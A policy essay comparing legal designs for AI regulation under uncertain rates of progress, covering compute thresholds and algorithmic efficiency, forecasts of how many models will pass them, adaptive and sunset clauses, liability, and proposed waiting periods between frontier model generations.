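A legislature needs different timelines for different laws. A law meant to stop AI from helping someone build a biological weapon has to be in place when the first capable model appears, even if hardly anyone uses that model. A law on job losses or hiring software can usually come later, because companies must first buy the technology and reorganize their work around it. Legislators who apply one timeline to both will probably be late with the weapons law or early with the employment law.

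A national average can also hide faster adoption in some industries. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, so a rule that took effect when half of all businesses used it would come late for programmers.

### Seven designs compared

The table compares the main designs from the earlier cases. Many laws, including the EU AI Act, combine several of them.

| Design | Examples | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | If progress takes another form |
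|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Automated highway by 1997; EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | Duties start after the products are in use | The date passes unmet, or legislators postpone it | The target may describe something nobody builds |
| Fixed threshold | 2,000 MTOPS; 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | It covers ordinary products, or misses capable ones that need less computing | It stays useful for longer | It counts the wrong thing, as with linked computers |
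| Update power | Computer export limit; EU compute threshold | Works if officials act quickly and can move the number either way | Officials can leave the number alone | Works only if officials can also change the measure |
| Sunset clause | Internet tax ban | The law may be outdated years before it expires | The law may expire before anyone can judge it | Legislators can rewrite the law, if they debate the renewal |
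| Trigger | 85 percent test for digital television | Takes effect without a new vote, once someone has measured the event | May never take effect | The event may no longer mean what legislators thought |
| Yearly correction | Cellulosic fuel quota | Works only if the number can move in both directions | Works well, though a bad schedule can survive for years | Depends on the definition; gas filled most of a quota that supporters expected ethanol to fill |
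| General standard | Section 230; California's "safe to operate" test for cars | Applies at once, but someone has to judge the new cases | Costs little | Adapts best, though the answer is uncertain until a court or agency decides |

Most of these designs handle slow AI progress more easily than fast progress, unless a law requires someone to buy a product that does not exist yet. Fast progress is a bigger problem for laws meant to prevent injury, because the injury may happen before the law is corrected.

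### A 47-fold fall in three and a half years

Suppose the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to that. Epoch AI found that the requirement halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold in *The Price of Progress* (2025), but for running a finished model rather than training one.

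The next test uses the timetable in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let an official raise the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but not lower it. The bill calls for a review at least every two years and a 180-day wait after a new regulation. Writing the regulation might take a year.

1. After two years, when the review takes place, the requirement has fallen 3<sup>2</sup>, or ninefold. A capability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations now takes 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.
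2. After another year of rulemaking, it has fallen 27-fold, to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>.
3. After the half-year wait, it has fallen 3<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 47-fold, to 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

By then a developer could match the original model with about a fiftieth of the computing and stay below even the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The official could not respond, because they would only have the power to raise the threshold. Even an official who could lower it would be late, because a threshold based on the evidence at the review would be 5.2 times too high by the day it took effect.

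Threefold may also be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The next table shows the effect of different rates and delays. The three-month delay is the time the European Parliament and Council normally have to object to a new EU threshold, and excludes the time the Commission needs to write it.

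| Yearly fall | Fall after 3 months | Fall after 1 year | Fall after 3.5 years | Operations then needed for what once took 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 11-fold | 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 47-fold | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 10-fold | about 3,200-fold | 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 50-fold | 2.7-fold | 50-fold | about 880,000-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

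The lower rows are hard to believe as predictions, because few trends that steep continue for three and a half years. The evidence is also poor. The published estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because companies often keep their training figures secret. A tenfold annual rate would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart, and the post's author finds it hard to see how better algorithms alone could explain that.

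Much of the gain may come from better training data, including material produced by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early small model, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computing because its developers trained it to imitate the larger one. A company whose model is above a compute threshold can therefore follow every rule and still make it easier for others to build a similar model below the threshold.

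MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures this kind of catching up directly, by tracking the least computing that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. That is close to what a regulator would want to know. The 60-fold result depends on the weight the author chose for each level, so it is better read as a warning about how high the rate could be than as a central estimate. Even if the computing requirement fell only twofold a year, it would fall 11-fold before a new American threshold took effect.

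Meanwhile, the average training run has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). If that continued for three and a half years, training runs would become 128 to 280 times as large. A threshold meant to cover only the largest models would have to rise from 10<sup>26</sup> to more than 10<sup>28</sup>, while one meant to cover a fixed level of capability would have to fall to about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The first threshold would then be at least 6,000 times the second. The EU's instruction to follow the state of the art does not specify which threshold the Commission should aim for.

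### What 165 models would mean for a regulator

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They projected that the world's total computing for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided the training share among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative totals, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

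| End of year | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The latest actual count they give, from April 2025, was about 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> and two above 10<sup>26</sup>. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace the year would have ended with about 55, above the median forecast but within the forecast range. Two months of releases are weak evidence of the year's pace, and the count does little to test the forecasts for later years.

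The paper also checks its method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside its ranges. This is weaker support than it appears, because the method was built with data from the same years. According to the paper, its database leaves out less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. At that size, each person would have about two models to watch at the end of 2026, when 77 are forecast to be above the EU threshold, and between four and five at the end of 2028, when the forecast is 165. Keeping the 2026 ratio would take 77 staff at the end of 2028, or anywhere from 48 to 143 across the forecast's range. If the unit kept 36 staff and examined only new models, it would have about 1.1 person-years for each one in 2026 and 0.75 in 2028.

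The actual workload could be lighter, because some of these models will never be sold in Europe, or heavier, because companies that substantially modify a model may take on duties too. The workload also depends on the task. A California official who receives a report on each new frontier model could read several dozen a year without much trouble, but testing that many models for dangerous abilities would take a far larger staff.

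*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) objects that compute thresholds written for exceptional models will come to cover ordinary ones, and the forecast supports this objection. One answer is to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. On the median forecast, this tenfold increase would delay the problem by about two years, since it would leave 81 models covered at the end of 2028, about as many as the present threshold covers at the end of 2026.

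Another answer is a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan for a steady workload. But as the largest models grew, the rules would stop covering older types of model, even though any dangerous ones would be no safer and more companies would be able to build them.

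A fixed compute threshold can thus be too low and too high at once. A growing number of models pass it, including some that are no longer remarkable, while capable models trained more efficiently stay below it. The 1997 computer export limit was mainly too low, so raising it made sense. Raising an AI threshold would leave the regulator with fewer models to oversee, but a larger number of capable models would fall below it.

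### Laws that switch on when effects appear

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures pass rules for several possible futures instead of guessing which one will arrive. If AI caused heavy job losses, one set of laws would provide extra unemployment benefits and raise taxes on the rich. If employment grew, another set would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Taxes and benefits could also rise on a sliding scale as incomes became more unequal. Skladany also suggests restrictions on AI models that tighten as the models become more capable, such as a ban on training them with research about human psychological weaknesses once they reach a set benchmark.

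The appeal is that legislators could agree on a response without agreeing on a forecast. A member who expects no job losses can vote for benefits that would cost nothing if that forecast is right. Skladany adds that companies would know the rules in advance, and that problems are easier to deal with before they grow.

However, effects can be measured only after they occur. Unemployment figures may still be a reasonable guide to when displaced workers need help, since the government can pay benefits after someone loses a job. But a count of deaths would be a terrible trigger for rules on biological weapons. When harm is irreversible, the law has to respond to what a model can do, which requires a reliable test of capability.

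FrontierMath shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. If a legislature had tied safety duties to FrontierMath scores in July 2025, the top scores would have been close to the maximum 14 months later. Epoch AI notes that developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them as useful for other tasks. A legal trigger would reverse the incentive, since a company might prefer a low score on a test that brought new duties.

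Skladany's plan still requires legislators to think of the branches in advance. Nobody drafting the EU's 2021 categories wrote a branch for general-purpose models. Skladany replies that a legislature can always amend an adaptive law. That is true, but relying on amendments weakens the promise that companies will know the law in advance.

### Expiry dates and planned reviews

Dickinson and Frazier would prefer fewer technology laws, but they recommend three safeguards for any that legislators pass. A rule should expire unless evidence justifies renewing it. It should take effect only once the agency can enforce it, a condition they call a sunrise clause. The statute should also require a later study of whether the rule worked, and specify who conducts it, what they measure and which findings lead to repeal.

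These conditions would have helped with the internet tax ban, which Congress repeatedly extended by changing little more than the date. They would also help with AI, where an early rule may rest on a mistaken picture of the technology. But if progress is fast, a safety law could expire during a legislative deadlock in the year people needed it. A sunrise clause has a similar weakness, because opponents could stop a law from ever starting by refusing to fund the agency.

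The risk policy scholars Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen describe a less drastic approach called planned adaptation. Rulemakers commit in advance to revisiting a rule and arrange to collect the evidence they will need. The rule stays in force until they change it, so a deadlock does not remove it. California's SB 53 uses part of this approach in its yearly review of definitions, and companies' reports under the law should supply some of the evidence.

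The strongest objection to planned adaptation is that it is too slow. Suppose a government reviews its threshold every year, writes a new rule in six months and applies it 60 days later, so that the whole cycle takes 20 months. In that time, the computing needed for a given capability would drop about sixfold if it fell threefold a year, and about 46-fold if it fell tenfold a year. The larger drop is almost exactly the same as in the slow American example. Planned adaptation can keep up with AI only if the reviewer has power to act between scheduled reviews, or if the rule covers dangerous models below the threshold.

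Dickinson and Frazier themselves doubt that American legislatures will use these tools well. They argue that voters reward visible action and that a legislator who revises an earlier decision can seem to be backing down.

### Courts and existing law

Dickinson and Frazier would therefore rely mainly on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood about someone, a court can apply existing defamation law. If an automated machine injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Judges don't need to predict how the technology will develop, because they decide the dispute in front of them. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that legislators could not have anticipated.

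Dickinson makes this argument at greater length in *Law Proofing the Future*. People tend to admire a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. Legislators lack the detailed and changing knowledge needed to write good rules, large companies have the most influence over the result, and agencies find their own rules slow to change. One example is a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the largest platforms, stopped operating in the state.

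The New York ruling against Prodigy is evidence against relying on courts alone. It penalized an online service for screening posts, and Congress overrode it within a year by passing Section 230. Years of appeals might have produced a better rule, but services would have had reason to stop screening in the meantime.

Courts have a harder time with disasters. A company has too little reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay for. Proof can be difficult when thousands of people used the same model, and a lawsuit comes after the injury. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues for keeping liability in full and adding regulation. He also thinks a federal law should generally be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

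Dickinson and Frazier answer that courts have dealt with complicated machinery, drugs and aircraft, and that moving slowly can be better than making a lasting mistake. They allow narrow, temporary statutes for dangers that are truly new, which puts them closer to their opponents than their general argument suggests. Both sides could accept a short law on catastrophic risk. They disagree mainly about how likely the catastrophe is and how hard the law would be to repeal.

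### The case for acting early

Legislators can usually repeal a bad rule, but they cannot reverse a catastrophe. People who favor early AI rules often start there. Let *p* be the chance that a disaster comes before the legislature can act again, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the share of that loss an early rule would prevent. If the rule costs *c* a year and stays in force for *n* years, it is worth having when

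*p* × *r* × *L* > *n* × *c*.

Suppose a hypothetical rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. If it lasted ten years, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 10 percent to justify it, but if it expired after three years, that threshold would fall to 3 percent. A sunset clause therefore makes early action easier to defend, provided that legislators let bad rules lapse.

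Dickinson and Frazier dispute the assumption that repeal is easy. Companies build their businesses around a statute and then defend it, and a large state's rules can spread across the country. They cite California's flammability standard for furniture, which effectively became national and put potentially toxic flame retardants into homes. In effect, they argue that *n* is longer than legislators expect. This is a good argument against a costly rule aimed at a remote danger, but it is weaker if *p* is high, and forecasters disagree about *p* more than about any other number here.

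Amodei has moved toward earlier action. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that had gone in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

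### A wait between model generations

The most specific proposal came in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and wider measures to pace development. Amodei still opposes a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

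Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter voluntary wait is an argument for legislation, since a company that waits alone may fall behind competitors that don't.

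The wait has an unusual advantage as a legal design because it starts when a company finishes a model, so nobody has to forecast the date. If new models come every two years, a 60-day wait takes up about 8 percent of the interval. If they come every six months, it takes up a third, and if they come every two months, it takes up all of it. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when progress is fastest, and no official has to change a number. This delay provides the protection, unlike the statutory delay that held back the correction of the computer export limit.

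A waiting period may be too short to gain much time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. If the relationship stayed roughly linear, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months. These results come from one model of a process nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

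Other critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the danger point. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, because using up the American lead would not provide enough time. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate.

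A statute would also have to define when the clock starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a workable answer:

1. The developer files a digital fingerprint of a particular version of the model with an auditor.
2. For a set number of days, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The legislature would start with 10 days and might increase the period to 90.
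3. The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Very weak models are exempt.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

The comparison in step 3 prevents a company from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements, since the gains add up until they count as substantial. It also makes a compute threshold unnecessary. But someone still has to decide what "substantially more capable" means, and choosing 10 or 90 days requires a forecast of how long good testing takes. The post predicts that the period will need to be longer as models develop problems that only show up over longer tests.

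### Who measures, who must act, and who removes old rules

Every design except a plain date or expiry clause depends on a measurement or a judgment. Compute thresholds rely on figures from the companies, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records could help now. Software can also identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, though nobody has properly tested it against people trying to hide their training. Chips that count their own operations would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough are in use, or five and a half to eight years in all. By then, the threshold they were supposed to enforce might no longer matter much.

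Employment figures are better in this respect because a government statistics office collects them and no AI company controls the result. But they can't show whether an unreleased model is dangerous. Judging that requires evaluators who have access to the model and are paid by someone other than its developer.

If nobody acts, California's threshold would stay where it is, and so would the EU's, because, as Ansari notes, the EU law contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. Legislators could write one, for example by dividing the threshold by three every year. That would protect against official delay, but it would put a forecast back into the law, like the old table of fuel quotas. If efficiency actually improved tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 68 times too high after three and a half years. If efficiency gains stopped, the formula would keep adding small, harmless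 models to the regulator's list. A neutral official who corrected the threshold every year, under a duty to act that outsiders could enforce in court, would handle both errors better.

Finally, someone has to remove rules that no longer do anything. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, argues that obsolete provisions are a predictable result of how legislatures work. Politicians gain more from passing new laws than from maintaining old ones, and no institution has the job of searching the roughly 33 million words of the U.S. Code for dead text. In the 1980s the Justice Department spent two years trying to count the crimes defined in federal law, then gave up. The computer export statute, which sets its limit in a unit the government abandoned in 2006, is the kind of provision the study describes.

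Ho and colleagues worked with San Francisco's city attorney and used a purpose-built AI tool to search the city's laws. Lawyers and city staff then decided what to do with the results. The resulting ordinance, more than 350 pages long, removed about a third of the city's reporting requirements. Ho and colleagues contrast this with cruder attempts to use general-purpose AI, including a federal pilot in which the software misread the statute it was checking. For Congress, they propose "Sludge Units", which would assemble packages of repeals for a quick vote without amendments.

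Such a unit could delete the nanotechnology spending limits for 2005 to 2008 without much argument. An outdated compute threshold would be harder to delete, because it would still determine which companies had duties, and some of those companies would want to keep it. People would also be tempted to hide policy changes in a package that nobody can amend.

Adaptive laws would add more reporting requirements, such as yearly reviews, retrospective studies and notices to legislators. San Francisco had accumulated so many reporting requirements that it could drop a third of them. A legislature that orders a yearly report on its AI threshold should therefore name the official who must act on the report, and end the duty to report when the threshold is removed.
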